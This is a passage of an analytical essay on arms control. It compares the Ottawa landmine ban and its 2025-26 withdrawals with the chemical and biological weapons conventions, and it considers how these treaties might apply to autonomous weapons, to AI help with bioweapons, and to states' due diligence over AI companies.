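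## Landmines: a ban made without the great powers

The CCW's consensus rule also hindered efforts to ban landmines in the 1990s. A review conference that ended in May 1996 tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines, the small mines that maim or kill people on foot, but still allowed armies to use them. Werner Ehrlich, an Austrian diplomat at the conference, was so frustrated that he drafted a complete ban. In October, Canada invited governments to a conference in Ottawa. According to the United Nations (2010), the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, called for a treaty by the end of 1997 at the closing session, and Austria sent its draft around the world a month later.

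The Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty* reports that about 90 governments accepted the final text of the Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, on 18 September 1997. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, 122 countries signed it on 3 December, fourteen months after Axworthy's speech. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but they could not weaken the text because they had no veto.

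Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed the same route for autonomous weapons after Russia, the United States, India and Israel prevented the CCW from opening negotiations in December 2021. All four are also outside the Ottawa Convention. The CCW's mandate of November 2026 keeps the subject under the consensus rule until 2028, so the reason for the proposal remains. A separate process could probably produce a clear text quickly, but it is less certain that the text would change what armies do. The mine ban offers almost three decades of evidence on that question.

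### A definition without "primarily"

The Ottawa Convention forbids its parties "under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. It defines such a mine as one that will disable, wound or kill people and is "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The amended CCW protocol of 1996 uses nearly the same words but puts "primarily" before "designed". The ICRC strongly opposed the word, fearing that governments would abuse it.

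Some anti-tank mines have a tilt rod, a thin pole that stands up from the mine and sets it off when pushed over. The rod is meant to be hit by a tank's hull, but a farmer walking through tall grass can also push it over. Under the protocol, a government can admit this and still say that the mine is primarily for tanks, so the rules on anti-personnel mines do not apply. The Ottawa text removes that defence. The government has to argue instead that the mine was not designed to react to a person at all, even though it does. Some room for dispute remains, because "designed" can still refer to what the maker intended. Eight years after the parties had agreed the text, the ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2005) was still comparing their positions on tripwires, break wires and tilt rods. Canada's implementing act goes further than the treaty and covers mines "designed, altered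 or intended" to explode in response to a person.

The treaty does not ban ordinary anti-vehicle mines. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* reprints the clause that keeps such a mine legal even if it has an anti-handling device, which sets it off when somebody tampers with it. Lithuania used this exclusion in May 2025, announcing a plan to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus and Russia while the Ottawa Convention still bound it (Gosselin-Malo, 2025, *Lithuania to lay antitank mines along its borders with Belarus, Russia*).

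The same device can also be legal or illegal depending on how a soldier sets it up. The Russian MON-50 sprays hundreds of steel fragments in one direction. The treaty allows it if a soldier watches the path and fires it by hand, but bans it if he attaches a tripwire. Diplomats want to draw a similar line between drones that an operator fires and drones that select human targets themselves. A deminer can see a tripwire on a MON-50, but an inspector may not be able to tell by looking at a drone which kind it is.

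The treaty's wording still covers mines that use new technology. In 2025 a Russian soldier described a mine, allegedly dropped by a Ukrainian drone, with a microwave motion detector as its fuse. The ban covers this mine, even if the negotiators in 1997 did not foresee such a fuse, because it explodes when a person comes near. But the treaty also defines a "mine" as a munition for placing "under, on or near the ground", as Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine* shows. The ban therefore does not cover a munition that circles above a field with the same sensor. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would extend the Ottawa rule to the air.

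### Why most states gave up their mines

The treaty sets no penalties for a state that breaks it. Most parties obey anyway, and the simplest explanation is that they had little use for the mines. In January 2024 Latvia's top commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that far more efficient weapons were available, that mines do not work against mechanised infantry, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take many soldiers. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country did not need to leave the treaty to defend itself. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not regard the mines as a critical capability. Landmine Monitor, which quotes all three statements, campaigns against the weapon, but the statements come from the militaries of countries that border Russia.

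Joining required even less of states without a hostile neighbour. Tonga and the Marshall Islands, which joined in 2025, have no land borders. India, Pakistan, both Koreas, Israel and Iran are among the states that have consistently abstained from the UN's yearly resolution on the treaty. Several of them say they support the treaty's humanitarian aims but have unique security needs. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the ban was shallow for most of the states that joined but deep for many that refused.

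Stigma gives states another reason to comply. A government that uses a weapon others consider indecent loses reputation, whether or not it is a party to the treaty. If the weapon is worth $V$ to a state, the loss of reputation does it harm $C$, and others identify the user with probability $p$, stigma deters use when $pC \ge V$. For a weapon of modest value, with $V=2$ and an even chance of identification, a harm of 4 is enough.

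Governments behave as if $C$ is above zero. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered mines around occupied Izium in 2022, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Ukraine promised to examine the reports and later opened an investigation. It did not argue that the mines were justified. Ukraine and at least 46 other countries have condemned or expressed concern about Russia's use of mines, yet Russia continues to lay them.

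Aid for clearing mines helps poor countries meet their duty to clear land, but it is a limited incentive to comply because donors do not appear to withhold it from violators. The treaty gives parties a right to seek help, and foreign donors spent $761 million on mine action in 2024. Ukraine received a third of this money, more than any other country, even though it had been in breach of the treaty since 2010, when it missed its deadline for destroying its stockpile. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, was among the three largest donors.

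### Destruction, production and use

By 2025, 94 parties had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. This is the treaty's most durable result, because a government that changes its mind has to build new mines. Two parties have not finished. Greece missed its deadline in 2008, and Ukraine still reports a stock of close to 3.4 million mines, about as many as it has destroyed.

Landmine Monitor lists twelve states outside the treaty that produce the mines or have not ruled out doing so, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be producing them now. The other eight could be holding back because of stigma or because they have little interest in the weapon, and the list does not show which.

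States outside the treaty have continued to use mines. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since February 2022, and mine use there has been the most widespread in decades. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), the 2026 edition of the report counts at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, ten percent more than the year before. About half were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which is a party to the treaty, based on figures in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026). Casualty figures are a poor measure of new use, though. Syria's rose because refugees returned to land that already had explosives in it.

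The United States is the best case for the Ottawa Convention having an effect on non-parties. In 2022 the Biden administration used the treaty's own words when it promised not to "assist, encourage, or induce" anyone outside the Korean peninsula to do what the convention prohibits. It had also kept up a moratorium on exports, but that began in 1992, before the treaty existed, so the treaty can't have caused it. In November 2024 the same administration announced a transfer of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the convention that had promised never to acquire them. The Trump administration has since reversed earlier limits on use. *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the new report's finding that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026.

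Votes at the UN are weaker evidence. Support for the yearly resolution grew from 142 states in 1997 to 173 in 2024, but Myanmar has voted in favour since 2022 while its army has laid more mines.

### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state left the treaty in its first 26 years in force. Then, on 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawal. They said military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly, and they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April, although he said his country faced no immediate military threat. Lithuania had left the separate convention banning cluster munitions earlier in March, also citing the threat from Russia. TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty* reports that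 the speaker of the Lithuanian parliament explained the decision on mines by saying the enemy "is not bound by any conventions".

A party can leave the Ottawa Convention by giving six months' notice. If it is in an armed conflict when the six months run out, the withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict ends. The three Baltic states gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February.

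The bar on wartime exits is meant to keep the ban in force when armies most want to break it. If Russia had attacked Finland in December 2025, for example, the ban would have bound Finland for the whole war. But the bar also means that a government that sees even a small chance of needing mines has to leave in peacetime, before it knows whether it will need them. This may help explain why Estonia withdrew even though its defence minister said in March 2025 that it had no plans to use the mines at that time.

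Poland and Finland plan to produce mines, which goes further than keeping the option open. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers, about a quarter as many as parties have destroyed under the treaty, and its officials have said it might export some to allies. Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028. Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026) quotes Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International complaining that nobody presented data showing that such mines had stopped Russian troops in Ukraine.

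Ukraine could not leave the mine ban because it was already at war. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it would instead "suspend the operation" of the treaty, and a draft law set out a plan to do so until the war ends. Ukraine relies on the Vienna Convention's rule on a fundamental change of circumstances. It argues that when it accepted the treaty, it counted on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States had promised not to use force against it.

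Landmine Monitor replies that article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules this out during armed conflict. That seems too strong, since the article provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The stronger replies are that the Ottawa Convention applies "under any circumstances", permits no reservations and contains a specific rule against leaving in wartime, so its drafters plainly foresaw that a party might be invaded. Ukraine is probably in violation, but it would be hard to persuade a government to accept more casualties for a ban that its invader never joined.

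### Failure, or a norm that most states keep

The withdrawals closely fit the sceptical view of compliance. Of the six NATO members that border Russia by land, all but Norway have left the treaty. They stayed while they had little use for mines and left when their governments came to believe that mines might be useful. The treaty also never stopped Russia or Myanmar from using mines.

Defenders of the ban can answer that 162 states are still parties, down only four from 166 in 2025, before the withdrawals took effect. Lebanon joined in 2026 during a conflict, which is hard to explain if only safe countries join. The five states that left gave notice and stated their reasons rather than stockpiling mines in secret.

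The number of members overstates the treaty's success, because Tonga, which has little use for mines, counts as much as Poland. The withdrawals are stronger evidence for the sceptics, because they show that some states left once they had more reason to want mines. But the ban did delay rearmament. Finland destroyed its old stockpile, and it will have been out of the treaty for about two years before it starts producing new mines.

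### Applying the mine ban to autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated the way the Ottawa Convention was would start with a higher $V$ than the mine ban did. Commanders in Latvia and Estonia could name other weapons that did the job of a mine, but a government that expects its enemy to jam its drones has fewer substitutes for a drone that can finish an attack without an operator.

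Violations are also harder to identify with AI weapons than with mines. Mines stay in the ground, often with factory markings, and investigators can attribute some of them by type. Ukraine never stockpiled the PMN-4, for example, so a PMN-4 in a Ukrainian field points to Russia. Even then, the accused can deny it. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, also a party to the treaty, of laying fresh PMN-2 mines on their border. Cambodia said the mines were old, but a British expert judged from photographs that they had been there for a few months at most. Thailand requested clarification through the UN Secretary-General, under the treaty's procedure. Cambodia replied in October, but the 2026 report still treats the mine use there as unconfirmed. Investigators of a drone strike may have to establish both who sent the drone and whether an operator chose the target.

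If autonomy raises $V$ from 2 to 6 and the chance of identification falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the harm from stigma needed to deter a violator rises from 4 to 30. These figures are invented, but both changes make deterrence harder.

An Ottawa-style treaty could still be worth having for states that don't plan to build such weapons, particularly if it banned transfers and assistance. It might also make American allies more reluctant to join operations that use weapons they had renounced. But its effects would be easier to undo than the mine ban's. Poland needs factories to rebuild its mine arsenal, whereas an army that had switched off its drones' ability to select people as targets might need only a software update to restore it. Six months' notice of withdrawal would therefore give neighbouring states little protection.

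## Chemical and biological weapons, and AI help for their makers

A plant that makes vaccines or pesticides can often make weapons too, so a ban on biological and chemical weapons has to forbid activity that may look exactly like legal business. AI models with extensive knowledge of biology raise the same difficulty. The biological and chemical weapons treaties both define a violation by its purpose. The chemical treaty adds lists of chemicals, quantity thresholds and inspectors, while the biological one relies almost entirely on the definition.

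### A ban defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article I, parties may never develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventing disease, for protection or for other peaceful purposes. The article also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

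Article II of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a similar rule. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. The definition also covers munitions and devices specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, and equipment specifically designed for use with those munitions and devices.

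Under this general purpose criterion, the same substance can be legal for one holder and illegal for another. Doctors treat muscle spasms with tiny doses of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. A clinic may keep the toxin, but an army that stored kilograms of it would have to explain what peaceful purpose required so much.

A list of forbidden agents would be easier to apply, but it would go out of date. In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from a family that the CWC's lists did not include. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent's absence from the lists did not make it legal. The parties later added such agents to the strictest list, and the official text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, dates the change to 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.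 If the treaty had only banned listed agents, states could have made this one legally until then.

Biology may now produce such surprises more often. At the BWC talks in August 2026, the chair pointed to recent reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026), daily reports by the observer Richard Guthrie. Nobody could have listed those viruses in advance, but Article I still applies to them if somebody makes them without a peaceful justification.

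Governments can still disagree about which purposes are permitted. In 2002 Russian forces pumped a chemical into a Moscow theatre to subdue hostage-takers, and more than 120 hostages died. Because the CWC permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, lawyers could argue either way about whether this violated it. The parties took until 2021 to decide, by a vote, that using such chemicals as aerosols is not legitimate law enforcement.

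### Lists, quantities and inspections

The CWC's lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine who must report to inspectors, not what the treaty bans. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a party may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Schedule 2 lies in between and includes a chemical used to make both ballpoint-pen ink and mustard gas.

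The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets the thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals. For most chemicals in part A, a site must declare itself if it makes, processes or uses more than 100 kilograms a year, and it is subject to routine inspection above one tonne. For part B, the thresholds are one tonne and ten tonnes. A site that uses 500 kilograms a year of one of these part A chemicals must therefore declare itself but is not subject to routine inspection.

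The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. They choose sites so that nobody can predict when one will be inspected, give at least 48 hours' notice, and stay for up to 96 hours unless both sides agree to more. They visit a Schedule 2 site no more than twice a year. They compare production records with the declarations, check that the site isn't secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals, and take samples. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), which the World Federation of United Nations Associations wrote for students, describes a network of outside laboratories that analyse samples and must keep passing proficiency tests. An accused government would find it harder to dismiss these laboratories' results than an accusation from a rival's spies.

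Routine inspections cover only the sites that a government declares. The treaty also lets any party request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. However, the accused state may conceal secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and it can wait up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country before letting it into the site.

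No party is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. A government that asks for one may have to reveal how it learned about the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused government can claim it has been cleared. The procedure may still deter some cheating, but its deterrent effect is probably weakening after almost thirty years without use.

The CWC also gives states a commercial reason to join. Since 2000, parties may trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other parties. To receive Schedule 3 chemicals, a non-party must provide a certificate about their final use, under a clause reprinted in Acts Online's *Regime for Schedule 3 Chemicals and Facilities related to such Chemicals*. The ozone treaty uses similar trade measures. American chemical manufacturers estimated in the 1990s that staying outside the CWC could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports. Partly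 for this reason, they lobbied for ratification, even though the treaty would bring inspections, which the industry usually resists. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, days before it took effect.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) now has 193 parties. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and they had destroyed all of it by July 2023, when the United States finished. Unlike the landmine treaty, the CWC includes the United States, Russia and China. It may have reached so far partly because the large powers no longer had much military use for these weapons, which is also how sceptics explain the mine ban's success. But inspectors watched the destruction, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the governments' own claims.

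The figure covers only declared weapons. If Britain's accusation about Salisbury is correct, Russia kept or made a nerve agent that it never declared, although the OPCW had confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile.

### Syria

Syria joined the CWC under threat of attack. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared to bomb Syrian forces in response. Russia and the United States then agreed that Bashar al-Assad's government would join the treaty and give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried the last of them away by June 2014, during the country's civil war.

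Assad's forces later attacked towns with chlorine. Factories and waterworks worldwide use chlorine, and it isn't on any schedule, so Syria had no duty to hand it over. The general purpose criterion still made each attack a violation, because the army intended the gas to poison people. Syria had also kept some of its old programme. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW found the government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

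Russia then vetoed the renewal of that team's mandate in the Security Council. In 2018 the CWC's parties voted to let the OPCW itself identify attackers, a decision no state could veto. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including one on Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. In 2021 the parties suspended Syria's right to vote in the OPCW. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France, but each government decided to do so itself, outside the treaty.

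The definition therefore worked, and detection eventually did too, but the punishment was too weak. In the first section's example of a mild temptation, a detection chance of 0.11 was enough to deter cheating because exposure cut the cheater's later payoff from 3 a period to 1. If exposure had cut it only to 2.9, the required chance would have been above 2, which is impossible. Losing a vote in The Hague probably mattered little to a government that was fighting for survival and had a permanent member of the Security Council on its side.

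Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals still did some good, since Assad could not use them in the war's later years. After his fall in December 2024, the new government invited inspectors in. The OPCW said in 2025 that more than 100 sites might have belonged to the programme, several times as many as Assad had declared. After years of work on the declaration, inspectors had known that it was incomplete but not how much was missing.

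### Biological weapons without inspectors

The BWC has no organisation like the OPCW. Parties are meant to exchange information every year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but this is voluntary in practice, and only about half have taken part in recent years. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. Russia complained to the Council in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Two of the Council's fifteen members voted for the investigation Russia proposed, three voted against, and ten abstained.

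The Soviet Union showed how much a state could hide under such a treaty. It helped negotiate the BWC and was one of three governments that kept the treaty's official records. But in the 1970s it expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government did not believe them, but it had no right to inspect the plant, and some respected Western scientists found the story plausible. The defection of senior scientists, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, exposed the secret weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

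Former members of the Soviet programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, though the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. If Soviet leaders sincerely believed the Americans were cheating, both countries may have been in an assurance game, and inspections in America could have removed a reason for the Soviet programme. But the belief was also a convenient excuse for people whose careers depended on the weapons.

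After the Cold War, the parties tried to correct the treaty's weakness. FAS traces the effort to September 1991, when the parties created a group of experts to evaluate possible verification measures. They then negotiated a protocol, and by 2001 they had a draft that provided for declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The American negotiator argued that the measures would not detect cheaters, because a weapons programme could be small and hidden in an ordinary laboratory, and that visits would expose companies' trade secrets and the country's defensive research.

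The first of these objections had some merit. A chemical plant that makes weapons by the tonne leaves traces in its pipes and accounts, but microbes multiply, so a violator can start from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence quickly. Still, the objection sets too high a standard, because even a small chance of detection can deter a state that is only mildly tempted. Rejecting the protocol left the chance of detection the same as it had been during the Soviet programme. The risk to trade secrets was also real, but CWC inspections pose a similar risk and chemical companies have accepted them.

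After the American refusal, several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, but the negotiating group had to stop because it operated by consensus, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025).

Biological weapons nonetheless did not spread as widely as many had feared, and CBW Events credits much of this to the BWC. The treaty probably did help make them disreputable, but armies also had practical reasons to avoid them, since an infectious agent works slowly and can infect the side that released it. If AI made such weapons more controllable, this practical restraint would weaken, and the BWC would do little to replace it.

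### The American proposal for AI-based verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". NewsNation's *Trump announces AI project to enforce bioweapons rules* (2025) reports that he said he would meet other leaders about the project. The announcement surprised the people who work on the treaty because the United States had opposed verification for more than two decades.

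Commentators disagreed about how seriously to take Trump's plan. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), published on The Trench, a website about chemical and biological disarmament, pointed out that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, welcomed the plan and compared it with its own work on using machine learning to spot nuclear proliferation. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) advised the other parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

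Software that searched scientific papers, shipping records and satellite images for signs of undeclared laboratory work would probably give inspectors leads rather than proof. Suppose it watches 20,000 laboratories, of which 10 work on weapons, and it flags 90 percent of those 10 and 1 percent of the rest. It will flag 9 weapons laboratories and about 200 innocent ones, so about 96 percent of its alarms will be false. These numbers are invented, but any search for a rare violation has this problem. Someone would have to visit the flagged laboratories, and the BWC has no inspectors.

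Trust is also a problem. A government that comes under suspicion will want to know who trained the system and on what data. If the United States trained it, China and Russia could treat its results as another form of American intelligence. Publishing how the system works would reduce this distrust, but it would also show violators what to avoid.

The forum for negotiating such a system is a working group that the BWC's parties created in 2022 to strengthen the treaty, and it operates by consensus. When it ended a session in December 2025, it had agreed on about half of its draft report. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), when the group met again in February 2026, the Russian delegation called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, and the chair, visibly frustrated, rejected that description.

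By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the text, but they were not that close to verifying anything. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional until the parties adopt the whole report, and on the first day delegations reopened paragraphs they had accepted in private. The report would set up one body for scientific advice and another for cooperation and aid, and would leave verification to a further working group. Delegates were still arguing about what that group may discuss and whether any arrangements it considers could be legally binding. The United States raised the questions about the words "legally binding", eleven months after Trump's speech.

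The White House has also cut the staff who could have developed the idea. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of an August 2026 *Washington Post* article, reports that about 30 specialists worked on biosecurity in the White House under Biden. Trump's White House relies on a handful of people, including a part-time employee of the research organisation RAND and a junior fellow without access to classified information.

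The group's last session is scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference will consider its report in 2027. In August the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without an agreement the whole process could implode. The chair worries about delay even if the talks succeed, because any decisions the 2027 conference does not put into effect might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

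### Whether an AI model can be a weapon

Neither treaty mentions AI. Suppose a chatbot explains to a user why his attempts to grow a dangerous pathogen keep failing. The chatbot is not a biological agent. It could be "equipment", but the BWC bans only equipment designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes, and companies design general chatbots for many other things.

A model trained only to design pathogens for attacks is a harder case. Its purpose is hostile, but it helps create an agent, whereas "use" most naturally means releasing one. Software that steers a spraying drone over a city would fit the wording better. The CWC's definition is narrower still, because the equipment must serve "directly in connection with the employment" of chemical munitions.

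This gap hardly matters for a government's own weapons work. An army that trains a model to invent a pathogen it means to use is developing a biological weapon, which Article I forbids whatever the tools. The model would then be evidence of the violation. But the government might reply that it needs to predict new threats to prepare vaccines against them, which is a permitted purpose, and the computer files might look the same either way.

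The two treaties differ on giving advice to others. The CWC forbids parties to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the treaty prohibits, and "anyone" plainly includes terrorists. Article III of the BWC forbids parties to transfer biological weapons or related equipment to "any recipient whatsoever", but its ban on assisting, encouraging and inducing mentions only states, groups of states and international organisations.

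An intelligence service that handed a terrorist group a vial of anthrax would therefore violate Article III. If the service instead gave the group a chatbot adapted to answer its questions, a lawyer could argue that the service had transferred none of the forbidden items and assisted no state. The treaty's wording allows this reading, though it seems contrary to the treaty's purpose.

### What a state owes for private companies and users

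Most people who build or misuse AI models do not work for a government, and treaties do not bind them directly. But Article IV of the BWC requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons on its territory or anywhere under its control. The CWC is more specific, requiring parties to pass criminal laws that apply to everyone on their territory and to their own citizens abroad.

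United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously in April 2004, imposes similar duties on every UN member. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* lists eight states outside the BWC, including Israel, Egypt and Syria, and the resolution binds them too. States may not give "any form of support" to non-state actors who try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so the intelligence service in the example would breach the resolution. States must also enforce "appropriate effective" laws against private weapons work and helping or financing it.

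The resolution also requires controls on "related materials", a term that covers technology on a state's own control list if it could help to design or produce such weapons. A government could bring some AI models under this duty by listing them. The United States came close to doing this in January 2025, when it put the weights of the largest models (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its export control list. The rule exempted weights that a company publishes for anyone to download, and four months later the US government announced that it would withdraw the rule.

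A Security Council committee collects reports on how states carry out the resolution, but it cannot inspect or punish the states. Each state largely decides for itself which laws are "appropriate" and "effective".

Suppose a man in one country makes a toxin with advice from a chatbot run by a company in another country. He has committed a crime if his country has the required laws. The company's government is not automatically responsible, because international law does not normally treat a private company's acts as acts of the state. But the government could be in breach if it failed to take reasonable care, known as due diligence. The International Court of Justice explained such a duty in 2007, in a case about Serbia's obligation to prevent genocide in Bosnia. The court held that a state does not have to succeed, but must use all means reasonably available to it once it learns, or should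 have learned, of a serious risk.

Nobody knows exactly how a court would apply this to AI. By analogy, a country with leading AI companies would need some way to find out what their models can do, such as mandatory tests or reports. It would also need the legal power to require safeguards, and would have to use it after a credible warning. A poor country where somebody merely downloads a model would have to do much less, because it has less influence over the risk.

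A government's duty to take care continues after release if the company runs the model on its own computers. The company can watch for suspicious requests, close accounts and fix weak safeguards, and the government can require it to do so. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can run the model privately and train away its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The government's best opportunity to take care is therefore before publication.

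Once a model's weights are published, a state has to rely on other barriers. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report on American biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), treats AI models as only one part of prevention, alongside biological data, specialised AI tools for biology, and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In screening, a company that makes DNA to order checks whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous organism. This works the same way whether the customer's plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. A state that allowed open weights but required strict screening could reasonably claim to have taken care. That claim would be weak if the state had received serious warnings and still neither restricted open weights nor required screening.

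### How much AI helps

Due diligence depends on what a government should have known, so the strength of the evidence of danger matters. The best experiment so far is a randomised trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group.

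With 153 people in two nearly equal groups, those percentages correspond to four successes in the AI group and five in the other. Such small numbers cannot rule out a large effect. If AI had doubled the true success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the difference. The true rate with AI would have had to be about 22 percent for the trial to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out luck.

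The result does count against the idea that a chatbot from 2025 could turn most beginners into competent virologists, since about 95 percent of the people who had one did not finish. The experience of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is also consistent with this. The cult had money and trained scientists, but its repeated attempts to spread biological agents in the early 1990s made no one ill, and it killed people with sarin instead.

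AI developers' own findings are more worrying. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats, according to the *Washington Post* article that UNN summarises. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense concludes that language models can now give "meaningful technical guidance" throughout the process of engineering a pathogen.

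These findings are compatible with the trial. Anthropic was concerned about attackers with resources, who may already have skilled people and a laboratory, while Hong and colleagues tested beginners. The models are also about a year apart, in a period of rapid progress. Even useful guidance may not produce a working weapon, and experts cited in the *Washington Post* article see a significant barrier between digital technology and real biological systems.

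A finding of danger can delay a product or advertise how capable it is, so companies have reasons both to understate and to overstate the risk. Outsiders cannot easily check their findings, because publishing the most revealing test questions would help attackers. No trial has yet measured how much 2026 models help beginners at a laboratory bench, let alone trained scientists. Governments have been warned of the danger, but it has not been proven.

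### Why rivals might cooperate against private attackers

In September 2026, NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the American and Chinese presidents to start work on AI and biological weapons at their meeting. Less than a month earlier, *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) had dismissed calls for an international agreement on the subject as disconnected from reality.

Rival governments have reason to cooperate because neither gains if a terrorist obtains a pathogen that can cross borders. A state that cheats by running a secret army programme may gain an advantage over its rival, whereas one that fails to supervise its AI companies mainly saves money and trouble. Suppose two states are each deciding whether to test models before release, and each state's tests would prevent expected damage worth 3 at home and 4 in the other country. If testing costs each state 2, both will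 test for their own protection, whatever the other does, so they need no treaty or inspector.

If testing costs 5, neither state will test alone, although each would gain $3 + 4 - 5 = 2$ if both did. A state that skips its own tests while the other continues gets 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with $T=4$, $R=2$ and $P=0$. If each state gives the next period a weight of 0.9, a detection chance of about 0.11 is enough to sustain cooperation, so cooperation is still fairly easy to maintain.

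Resolution 1540 supports this argument. The United States, Russia and China all voted for binding duties to keep these weapons from terrorists, less than three years after the protocol to verify states' own behaviour had collapsed. Lewis's scepticism about a treaty with intrusive inspections seems justified, but it seems less so about shared standards for testing models or screening DNA orders.

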